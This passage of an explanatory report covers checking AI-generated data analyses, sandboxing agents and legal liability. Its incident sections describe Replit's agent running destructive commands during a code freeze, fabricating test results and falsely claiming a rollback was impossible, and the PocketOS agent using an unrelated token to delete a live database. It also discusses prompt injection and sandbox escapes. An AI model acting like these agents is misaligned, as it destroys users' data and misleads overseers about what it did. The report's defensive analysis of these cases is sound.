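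*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains a database query in plain-language steps and shows the intermediate result of each. If a step is wrong, the user edits its description and the model revises the query. *Flowco* (2025), which displays an analysis as a diagram, lets users write checks on each step, such as a minimum length for a list of results.

Other designs show the assistant's assumptions. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of an assistant. The first completed the whole task and then accepted follow-up requests. The second showed assumptions and code at every step. The third listed the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan and then the code. Users could edit the assumptions in the second and third versions. The shop owner could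 correct an assumption such as "Pending orders count as sales" without reading any SQL.

### Better checking or only more confidence?

An interface can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared three interfaces for a data-science agent, with five people using each. Participants had 30 minutes to produce a sound analysis, such as a demand forecast, and did two tasks each.

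One interface showed the agent's raw log of code, tool calls and messages. A second summarised the log at three levels of detail and warned of suspicious steps. The third, MUSE, had five levels of detail and similar warnings, and let users question, check and revise a step directly.

Participants completed five of ten tasks correctly with the raw log and nine of ten with each of the other two interfaces. The summaries and warnings appeared together, so the study can't show which helped. The sample is also small.

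Participants' average confidence rating was 5.80 with MUSE and at most 4.20 with the simpler summaries, although both groups had the same success rate. MUSE users resolved more of the warnings, 2.8 on average compared with 0.8. But people rarely acted on warnings about what the data meant. Those warnings led to only two revisions and one question. People more often acted on warnings with an obvious remedy, such as testing a forecast on more than one sample. Participants apparently couldn't tell whether they had the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, or the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6.

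Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a plan that users could edit before an assistant changed their spreadsheet. Twenty-four spreadsheet users tried the assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without the plan. They rated it more highly with the plan and made fewer later corrections, but the finished workbooks were not notably different. The tasks were open-ended, so the study did not measure how many wrong calculations people caught. The plans had at most seven one-sentence steps and left out technical details, so they would probably not have mentioned a missing filter.

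| Change to what the user sees | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps instead of paragraphs (Virk and Liu) | Clear improvement for one obvious flaw | No measurement |
| SQL in blocks instead of a whole query (Zhang and colleagues) | Many more errors found | No measurement |
| Summaries and warnings instead of a raw log (Chen and colleagues) | More tasks completed correctly | Higher with MUSE |
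| MUSE instead of simpler summaries (Chen and colleagues) | Same success rate, more warnings fixed | Higher confidence |
| A plan before the work starts (Kumar and colleagues) | No notable difference in the workbooks | Better ratings |

The clearest evidence is that showing SQL in blocks helps people find errors, but only among people who know SQL. These comparisons did not test intermediate tables or stated assumptions separately, so they can't show how much either helps.

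People may also accept a wrong answer because an AI suggested it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same pattern. These were general questions rather than data analyses, but the results suggest that an owner who first sees "110" may be less likely to question it than one who has already made an estimate.

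### When the model explains its own work

An explanation is a weaker check if the model that wrote the code also writes the explanation, because it can repeat its own mistake. Suppose the shop's query omits the refund filter and returns 110. The model still has the owner's question in its context, so it may write, "I averaged the November orders, leaving out refunds." This describes what the query should have done, so the owner would have no reason to object.

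Asking the model to review its query may not help much either. According to *SQLens* (2025), models tend to favour their own SQL, so they miss many errors.

Ordinary software can instead describe the query by fixed rules. For the faulty query, it might produce:

> Take the rows of `orders` where `month` is "2026-11". Return the average of `amount`.

The software never receives the owner's question, so it can't describe what the owner intended instead of what the code does. Its description doesn't mention refunds, so the owner has a chance to notice that they are missing.

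Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, built software that describes every filter, join, formula and treatment of missing values and ties in a query, and always produces the same text for the same query. To test whether the descriptions were complete, they gave four models either BIRD questions or exact descriptions of the reference queries. The models got 49% to 74% right from the questions and 96% to 100% from the descriptions.

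However, those readers were models. Fixed rules make a description accurate, but a full description of a long query would be long, and the user would still have to notice what was wrong or missing. In Virk and Liu's study, participants missed many of the flaws even though the explanations matched the code.

Explanations by current models seem more likely to leave something out than to say something false. Xu and colleagues tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two versions of GPT-6 (Sol and Luna) on 204 requests that each had two valid interpretations. When the models stated an interpretation, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it matched their SQL in 99% to 100% of responses. But they mentioned that there was a choice in only 38% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

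One request asked for "the average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50. A model could report either number as the average rental price per day, and the user would not learn that another calculation was possible.

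A different model's explanation can also leave out the detail that matters. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol translate queries written by GPT-6 Luna back into questions, without seeing the original questions, and then compare each new question with the original. This caught only 43 of 243 wrong queries (17.7%), and 89 of the 200 it missed got the highest similarity score. For example, "Who is the tallest superhero?" could describe both a query that returns one hero and one that returns two who are tied.

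Translating the queries block by block caught 153 of the wrong ones, but it also rejected 26 of the 62 correct ones, up from three. Many of its warnings would therefore lead users to look for errors that weren't there.

### Checks that need no code

An assistant can reveal an unstated choice between two interpretations by showing both results. Xu and colleagues propose that the model first decide whether a request has more than one reasonable interpretation, then answer each separately. The user sees the main answer, a sentence about the choice and the other result. On two sets of ambiguous requests, models returned every interpretation 29 to 63 percentage points more often with this method than when they gave a single answer.

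People can find it easier to choose between two results than between two formulas. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting transactions gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Someone who knows the region's business could probably choose between them without reading SQL. Showing the results helps only with interpretations the model recognises, and Xu and colleagues tested this method with simulated users rather than real ones.

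Users can also state what they expect and let software check it. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets them do this for web applications written by AI. In one example, a shop's page displays "Discount applied!" after a customer enters a promotional code, but the total doesn't change. The user clicks on the relevant parts of the page to specify that applying the code must update the total. FlowCheck turns this into a rule and uses fixed procedures to check the program's code against it.

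The researchers planted 30 faults in four applications. FlowCheck found all 30 with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 found 26, the best result from asking a model to find the bugs. The comparison favours FlowCheck, because every planted fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written. In an earlier study of 23 naturally occurring failures, its rules could fully express only 11. FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not whether the formula is right. The evaluation did not measure whether ordinary users could write good rules.

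A similar tool for data analysis could let the shop owner specify that refunded orders must not affect the average. Until such a tool exists, the owner can add a large refunded order to a copy of the data and ask the assistant to rerun the same code. If the average changes, the code is counting refunded orders.

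## What damage can the code do, and how is it contained?

The code can delete or change data, send private information to outsiders, or tie up a computer. How much harm it does depends mostly on what it can access.

Developers can restrict what the code can do at several levels, from database permissions to small virtual machines. Each restriction leaves some kinds of harm possible, and none prevents the code from producing a wrong answer.

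### Three sources of harm

Leaving aside deliberate attacks by agents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the harm has three main sources. The simplest is a mistaken command. Suppose the shop owner asks the assistant to remove November's refunded order from the database, and the model writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE month = '2026-11';
```

The line `AND status = 'refunded'` is missing. When the model left out a similar filter while calculating an average, the owner got a wrong number. Here the engine deletes all four orders instead of one and reports success.

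The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that protect company data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count can't show how common such damage is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

The second source of damage is prompt injection, which works because the model can't always tell the user's instructions from text in a file or web page. A program written to answer a user's harmless question may run normally and also send a customer list to a stranger.

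The third source is an application that runs the model's code with access to everything the application itself can reach, which may include stored passwords and other customers' records. A visitor with a very limited account could gain much more access by influencing what the model writes. A better model does not remove this weakness, because the weakness comes from how the developer built the application.

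The same problem arises on a personal computer. Merikan (2026) points out in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox* that an agent with unrestricted access to the terminal, where users type commands for the operating system, has the user's full privileges and can use their logged-in sessions.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs.

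Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reported that the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

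The agent ran destructive commands on SaaStr's live database despite a code freeze, after some queries had returned nothing. The freeze existed only as text in the model's context, and no software enforced it. SaaStr had not realised that the test and live versions of its application shared a database.

Afterwards, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked", but models' accounts of their own behaviour are weak evidence about its cause. The agent also fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry.

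The agent's most harmful statement to Lemkin was that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

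Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company's changes dealt with different parts of the failure.

| What went wrong | What Replit changed |
|---|---|
| Test and live versions shared one database | Separate databases for each |
| The agent made changes during a freeze | A mode in which the agent only plans |
| The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | Better rollback, and access to Replit's documentation for the agent |

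Within days, Fortune (2025) reported the first two changes and the improved rollback. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced the access to documentation and a clearer display of which database is which. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the agent's changes now go into the development database, and a developer has to move them into the live one by hand. The two kinds of database now run on different companies' infrastructure, according to Replit's documentation.

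Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Better documentation helps only if the agent uses it.

### An agent deletes PocketOS's data in nine seconds

A similar deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published a detailed account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. After recovering the data, the hosting company, Railway, gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the events.

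PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming assistant, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing. When the agent found a login credential that didn't match, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

To do this, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets software send instructions to an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion request, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

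Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked why it had, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but the quoted wording covered only Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Such a rule is an instruction to the model and can't block a request.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete storage. Abdelwahab confirms that it gave access to the whole account, and describes narrower tokens that Railway also offered, which restrict access to one workspace, project or environment. But Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also complains that tokens could not be limited to particular operations, and the narrower tokens only partly address this complaint.

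The deletion took effect immediately because the agent used Railway's API, the interface for software. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

The backups seemed to disappear too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the latest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

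Railway later restored the database. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway then applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware also reported these changes.

Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits an agent's actions, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. Abdelwahab, who recommends the connection, therefore goes too far when he says these features make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue".

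### Limiting what the code can reach

Developers can combine several defences. The table lists them roughly from restrictions on access to stronger separation from the rest of the computer.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Changing or deleting records | Reading private records |
| No stored credentials | Using a key found on the computer | Misusing access the task requires |
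| Blocked network access | Contacting outside services | Damaging local files |
| Time and memory limits | Endless loops and enormous joins | A quick deletion |
| Container | Reaching most files outside it | A flaw in the shared operating system |
| Intercepted system calls | Most direct requests to the main operating system | A flaw in the intercepting software |
| Small virtual machine | Direct use of the main operating system | A flaw in the virtual machine software |

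A read-only account lets code look at data without changing it. In the database engine PostgreSQL, an administrator could create one for the shop's assistant with two commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO assistant;
```

`SELECT` is permission to read. If the assistant now runs the faulty deletion, PostgreSQL refuses:

```
ERROR:  permission denied for table orders
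```

If the database account lacks permission to run a command, PostgreSQL will keep rejecting it however the model rewrites it. This restriction protects equally well against mistakes and prompt injections.

Read-only access is one way to apply least privilege, the principle of giving code only the access its task needs. The assistant can still read every customer's name, though it doesn't need names to calculate an average. The administrator could instead let it read only `amount`, `status` and `month`. But it then couldn't count customers, so stricter permissions also mean it can answer fewer questions. When a task requires changes, the assistant can work on a copy of the data.

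A company can go further and stop the model from writing queries. Agrawal (2026), in *REGAL*, describes a prototype at Adobe in which the model chooses from a fixed list of tools, each of which returns a measure that engineers defined. The software checks the user's permissions before it runs a tool. Agrawal argues that letting the model write its own SQL would require extra safeguards to guarantee read-only access and limit costs. As with other systems limited to approved definitions, the assistant can't answer a question that no tool covers.

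### Credentials and network access

Credentials are passwords, tokens and other keys that give access to an account. A database account with limited permissions offers little protection if the code can find a more powerful credential in another file, as the PocketOS agent did.

Merikan suggests asking an agent to list every credential it can find, without printing the values. A short list does not prove safety, because the agent usually names only the common places, even though it may be able to read almost everything on the computer.

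One solution is to keep keys outside the environment where the code runs. In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy (a program that passes on network requests) runs on the user's computer and adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent never has access to it (Bisi, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Kits*).

But hiding a key from the agent doesn't reduce what the key allows. If the proxy added an account-wide Railway token to every request, the agent could still delete the database without seeing the token. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that an agent inside a sandbox still holds every key it was given. The open-source tool it describes, Nono, therefore gives each tool call its own limited permissions.

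Blocking network access stops code from sending data to outsiders. It would also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which went through Railway's API. But an agent that manages a company's hosting needs to contact the hosting company. Developers often use an allowlist, which permits connections only to named sites.

An allowlist of approved sites is safer than open network access, but code can still send data out through one of those sites. In *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, Holloran (2026) therefore calls for restricting both file and network access and keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. The code can't send a customer list anywhere if it can't read the file.

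### Time and memory limits

Limits on time and memory stop code before it uses up a computer's resources. Suppose the shop has 100,000 orders and 100,000 parcels, and the model leaves out the condition that matches orders to parcels. The database engine would try to produce 10 billion rows. A 30-second limit would stop the query, and the model could then look for the mistake. This also saves money on cloud databases that charge by the amount of data a query reads.

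Time limits do almost nothing to prevent deletion. Deleting the PocketOS database took nine seconds, well within the limits that Google and Anthropic set. A short limit can also stop a valid analysis of a large dataset before it finishes.

### Containers, intercepted calls and virtual machines

The remaining defences are types of sandbox, and they differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls files, memory and network connections. To open `orders.csv`, a Python program sends the kernel a request, called a system call, because it can't read the disk itself.

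A container gives a program its own set of files and hides most of the rest of the computer. The program's system calls still go to the host's kernel, which runs the whole machine, so a serious flaw in that kernel may let code escape the container. The container also doesn't protect folders the user has shared with it.

Software such as Google's gVisor runs between a program and the host's kernel. It receives each system call, handles most of the work itself and sends only a restricted set of requests to the kernel, according to Docker's website. When a Python program opens a file, for example, the request goes to gVisor instead of the kernel. The security company Pillar Security, which reviewed 14 sandboxes for coding agents, notes that safety then depends on gVisor working correctly.

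A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. The Python program's request goes to the microVM's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. In *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, Sekaran and Selajev call this the main difference between Docker's two products.

The extra separation of a microVM adds little startup time. Pillar Security gives starting times of about 150 milliseconds for E2B, which uses microVMs, and about 90 for Daytona, which uses containers. Amazon also runs customers' programs in microVMs, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for Apple computers.

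In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured how much five sandbox products interacted with the host's kernel. They ran the same short data-analysis program 100 times in each product and counted the different kinds of system call the sandbox software made to the host.

| Product | Type | Kinds of system call |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | microVM | 8 |
| E2B | microVM | 13 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 25 |
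| gVisor | intercepted system calls | 41 |
| Daytona | container | 62 |

A sandbox that makes fewer kinds of call to the host's kernel depends on fewer parts of it. The three types of sandbox fall into the expected order on this measure. A second measure counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks were reachable from each sandbox. gVisor did best with 5 and Arrakis, a microVM, did worst with 12, so a microVM is not automatically the safest choice. The researchers tested default settings on one machine and deliberately gave no overall ranking.

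Products differed widely in how quickly they adopted security fixes. Some included a fix at once, while others were still using software that was more than a year old. These delays matter because sandboxes themselves can have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes flaws that researchers reported in 2026, including one in a widely used product.

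### How current tools combine the defences

In November 2026, the security company Kudelski Security published *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), which compares four sandboxing tools for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox put the agent in a microVM, while nono and NVIDIA's OpenShell have the existing kernel enforce rules on the agent's process. The table draws on descriptions from the tools' makers and users.

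| Tool | Separation | Further protection |
|---|---|---|
| nono | Kernel rules on files | Limited authority for each tool call |
| Docker Sandboxes | microVM | A proxy adds credentials outside the sandbox |
| microsandbox | microVM | Placeholders instead of real credentials |
| OpenShell | Kernel rules on files and system calls | Blocks outgoing connections unless the user allows them |

The details for the last two come from microsandbox and NVIDIA. Kernel rules are convenient because the agent can keep working with the user's ordinary files and programs, but the agent still shares the host's kernel. *SideKernel* cautions that such rules are hard to compare with a microVM because the result depends on the kind of attack.

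The approaches can also be combined. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) recommends using OpenShell with a Red Hat product that separates workloads more strongly, since no single technology covers every threat. Red Hat benefits from this recommendation, but the argument is sound. Code inside a microVM can still misuse a connection to an approved service, and code restricted by network rules can still exploit a flaw in the kernel.

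Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, runs the agent outside the sandbox but runs every command it issues inside, where the command can access only the folders and sites the user has allowed. Willison released three prototypes, which work with several existing agents.

In a September 2026 test reported in *AI Insight #5*, TNG Technology Consulting told agents built on Claude models to break the rules of four sandboxes, with approval requests switched off. None of the sandboxes blocked everything. One prevented changes outside the project folder but allowed too much reading and network access. In another, the agent wiped all the files in its container but did not harm the computer outside it. TNG developed two of the four tools itself, and the results depend partly on how it configured them.

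### What a sandbox costs and what it can't fix

Restrictions also hinder legitimate work. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that analyses recordings of brain activity by writing complete Python scripts. The scripts prepare the data, send it to one of nine specialised models and train a classifier on the result. They run in a sandbox, but this kind of work often needs software libraries that a general-purpose sandbox may not include.

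A correct script fails if it needs a library that is missing and the sandbox blocks downloads. The model may then rewrite the analysis using the libraries it has. The new script may run without an error but use a less suitable method, so a safety restriction can make the answer worse. Installing a tested set of libraries in advance avoids much of this problem without opening the network to every site.

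A sandbox also doesn't prevent wrong answers. It limits what an agent can do, "not what it chooses to do", as the personal blog georgebuilds puts it. If the shop's query counts the refunded order, it returns 110 instead of 80, whether it runs on an ordinary laptop, in a container or in the most secure microVM. The query reads only permitted data and breaks no rule, so a sandbox doesn't block it.

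A sandbox can't prevent all destructive commands. Replit's agent had permission to change the live database, so running it in a microVM would not have protected the data. The PocketOS agent used a valid token, which it read from a file. A sandbox would have helped if it hid that file, but not if it shared all the user's files.

### Backups and trial runs

Backups are the main protection when code has a legitimate reason to change data. They help only if the command that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. PocketOS believed for more than a day that it had lost both its data and its backups, because the ordinary backups belonged to the deleted volume.

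An owner should also know in advance how to restore a backup and how long that takes. PocketOS got its data back, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday without it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse case, in which an agent wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work.

Delayed deletion is a simpler safeguard. The service hides the data at once but keeps it for a fixed period, such as Railway's 48 hours. This protects against mistakes that someone notices within that period. It wouldn't help if an assistant deleted last year's orders and nobody looked at them until the annual accounts were due.

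A dry run shows the effect of a command before it becomes permanent. Many databases can do this with a transaction, a group of changes that the engine either saves together or cancels together:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE month = '2026-11';    -- reports that it deleted 4 rows
ROLLBACK;                   -- restores all 4
```

The owner expected to remove one refunded order, so they can spot the mistake from the number 4 without knowing SQL. The harness should control the transaction, because a model that can write `COMMIT`, the command that saves the changes, could make the deletion permanent.

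Cancelling a database transaction can't undo actions outside the database, such as sending 500 emails during a trial run. Railway's website instead collects proposed changes to a hosting account, displays them together for review and applies them only when the user confirms.

### Human approval

Many assistants ask the user for approval before running a command. This can stop a destructive action if the user understands the request and is paying attention. The shop owner would have to notice a missing line of SQL, and studies of people reviewing AI analyses suggest this is unlikely.

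Requiring a person to approve commands is less useful when the requests are frequent. Holloran gives the example of a programmer who is asked for the fortieth time in one afternoon to approve the same routine test. Someone who has approved 39 harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely, even if it is different.

One developer, writing on Docker's website, admits they stopped reviewing an agent's individual changes and looked only at the outcome, so the agent could have altered an automated process without their noticing. Docker published this account to promote its sandboxes, but the habit is plausible because reading every change uses up much of the time the agent saves.

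Requiring approval is a much stronger safeguard when the harness or the database holds back the command until a person responds, because the model can't skip that step. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show him every change first, but this relied on the agent to follow the instruction.

A sandbox can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. Docker Sandboxes, for example, lets an agent work inside a microVM without asking. The user can then require approval only for actions that reach beyond the sandbox or can't be undone. The agent could read a database's `orders` table without approval but would need it to delete rows.

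Crane proposes that services require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message or email. For the shop, ordinary software could do a dry run of the command and then send the owner a message: "This command will permanently delete 4 orders worth 440. Continue?" An owner who had asked to remove a single refund of 200 could notice the error from either the number of orders or the total before losing any data.

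## Who is responsible when the answer or the code does harm?

Several parties usually share responsibility, because each controls a different part of the work. A Canadian tribunal and California's legislature have both rejected the excuse that an AI system acted on its own. A business that loses money because of a wrong figure has less legal protection. As of early December 2026, two important sets of EU rules had not yet taken effect.

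### Who contributes to one answer

Suppose the shop now has employees, and one asks an AI assistant for the average order value in November. The employee is the user, and the shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. A software company made the application, including the harness. A model provider trained the model and runs it, and a sales platform owns the database of orders. One company or person can have several roles. OpenAI is both application maker and model provider for ChatGPT, and a shop owner who works alone is both user and deployer.

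The model leaves out the refund filter, so the employee reads an average order of 110 instead of 80. The shop earns 10% on each order before delivery, which costs 10. An average order of 110 would earn 11, enough to cover delivery, so the manager makes delivery free. But the shop really earns 8 on an average order, so it now loses 2. After 5,000 orders it has lost 10,000.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Records it holds |
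|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (user) | That refunds should not count | Compared 110 with earlier months | The question and the written answer |
| Shop (deployer) | That a pricing decision depended on the figure | Defined "order value" and required a second check | The decision and who approved it |
| Application maker | How much of the work the screen shows | Displayed the filters and the number of orders | The code and the executed result, if it stores them |
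| Model provider | How often the model makes such mistakes in tests | Improved the model and published its error rates | The model version, and perhaps the requests |
| Sales platform (data owner) | That `orders` includes refunded orders | Explained this in the table's description | The history of changes to the data |

The application maker had the query but could not know what the shop meant by the question, and the employee, who did know, probably never saw the query. The shop still bears a large share of the responsibility because it knew what was at stake and could easily have checked the figure against its own accounts. The application maker's share grows if its screen showed only the number. Showing the query would have been only a limited safeguard, since people who can't read code miss many errors in an analysis.

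### When the code deletes data

When a model runs a destructive command, more of the responsibility falls on whoever granted the access. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to remove one refunded order, and the model's command deletes all four. The model made the mistake, but no provider can guarantee that a model will never omit a line. The shop could have given the assistant a read-only account, the application maker could have required a dry run, and the platform could have delayed the deletion. These measures work even if nobody predicts the particular error.

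The records are also split between the platform and the application. The platform's log should show which account deleted the rows and when, but only the application can show what the employee asked for and whether anyone approved the command.

In the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS was the user and deployer, Cursor made the application, Anthropic provided the model and Railway stored the data. PocketOS could have kept its token out of the agent's reach, but it did not know that the token could delete storage. Railway did know, and from the start it could have given deletion requests from software the same 48-hour delay as those made on its website. In the earlier Replit incident, one company supplied both the agent and a setup in which test and live versions shared a database, so less of the blame could fall on others.

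### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a tribunal may treat a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

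Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

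The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada's chatbot misstated a written policy, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The case involved no generated code, but the tribunal's reasoning would still apply to a shop whose assistant calculates customers' refunds and quotes the wrong sum.

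It fits the free-delivery decision less well. The shop itself relied on the answer there, so in a similar claim against the application maker, the shop would have to show that it was reasonable to act on 110 without checking it. Warnings such as OpenAI's advice to review results before relying on them make that harder to show. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

### California's law on the "autonomous AI" defence

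The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a related principle to the state's civil code. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In the shop example, it would cover the shop, the application maker and the model provider, but probably not a sales platform that only stored the data.

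AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove every element of their case, and the defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. If the shop sued the application maker over the deleted orders, the maker could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted on its own, but it could show that the shop had given the agent an administrator's account.

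The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared it would exclude this kind of evidence. The final text explicitly protects it. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's. The law may therefore change few outcomes, although claimants would no longer have to argue the point.

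### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs and leaves compensation to other laws. Its most relevant duties here apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. An assistant that averages a shop's orders is not high-risk, but it probably would be if it also scored the shop's job applicants.

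| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

The Act's "provider" is the company responsible for the whole AI system, which may be the application maker rather than the company that trained the model. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer can also become the provider if it changes a system. A shop that turned a general assistant into a tool for scoring job applicants could therefore take on the provider's heavier duties.

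Article 12 requires logs to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*. It doesn't list generated code as something to record. A provider of a code-running system still has good reason to log the code, because a wrong figure would be very hard to trace without the SQL.

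The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties in full. The people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

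None of these three articles applies yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, *Article 12* on the AI Act Documents website gives a date of 2 August 2028.

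People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A shop owner who uses an assistant for business is not exempt, but the high-risk duties would not apply to using it to calculate a simple sales average.

### A generated calculation in a bank

Banks have their own rules on internal controls, and the AI Act builds on them. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose monthly debt payments are at most 35% of their income. An applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 900 towards three loans, which is 30%. A bank employee asks an assistant for the ratio. The model's query joins the loans to a table of contact addresses. One loan, with a monthly payment of 300, has two addresses, so the query counts that payment twice. It returns 1,200 ÷ 3,000, or 40%, and the bank rejects the application.

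From December 2027, an assistant that the bank uses to assess credit in this way would probably count as high-risk. The bank would have to tell the applicant that it was using such a system to help make the decision. It would also have to assign a competent employee to oversee the system, with the authority to intervene, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose.

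Article 26 allows financial institutions such as banks to fulfil the general duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must also keep the system's logs with the documents that financial law already requires, so a generated calculation becomes part of a bank's ordinary files, where its auditors and supervisors can look for it.

A bank can test a fixed formula once and then use it for every applicant, but a model may write a different query each time. Storing and checking every query would be slow. The bank would do better to have the model find the applicant and let a tested program calculate the ratio, just as verified medical calculators outperformed generated ones.

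### Software as a product

The EU's revised product liability rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), count software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. The developer of an AI system is therefore liable for defects in the same way as the manufacturer of a kettle. To claim compensation, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

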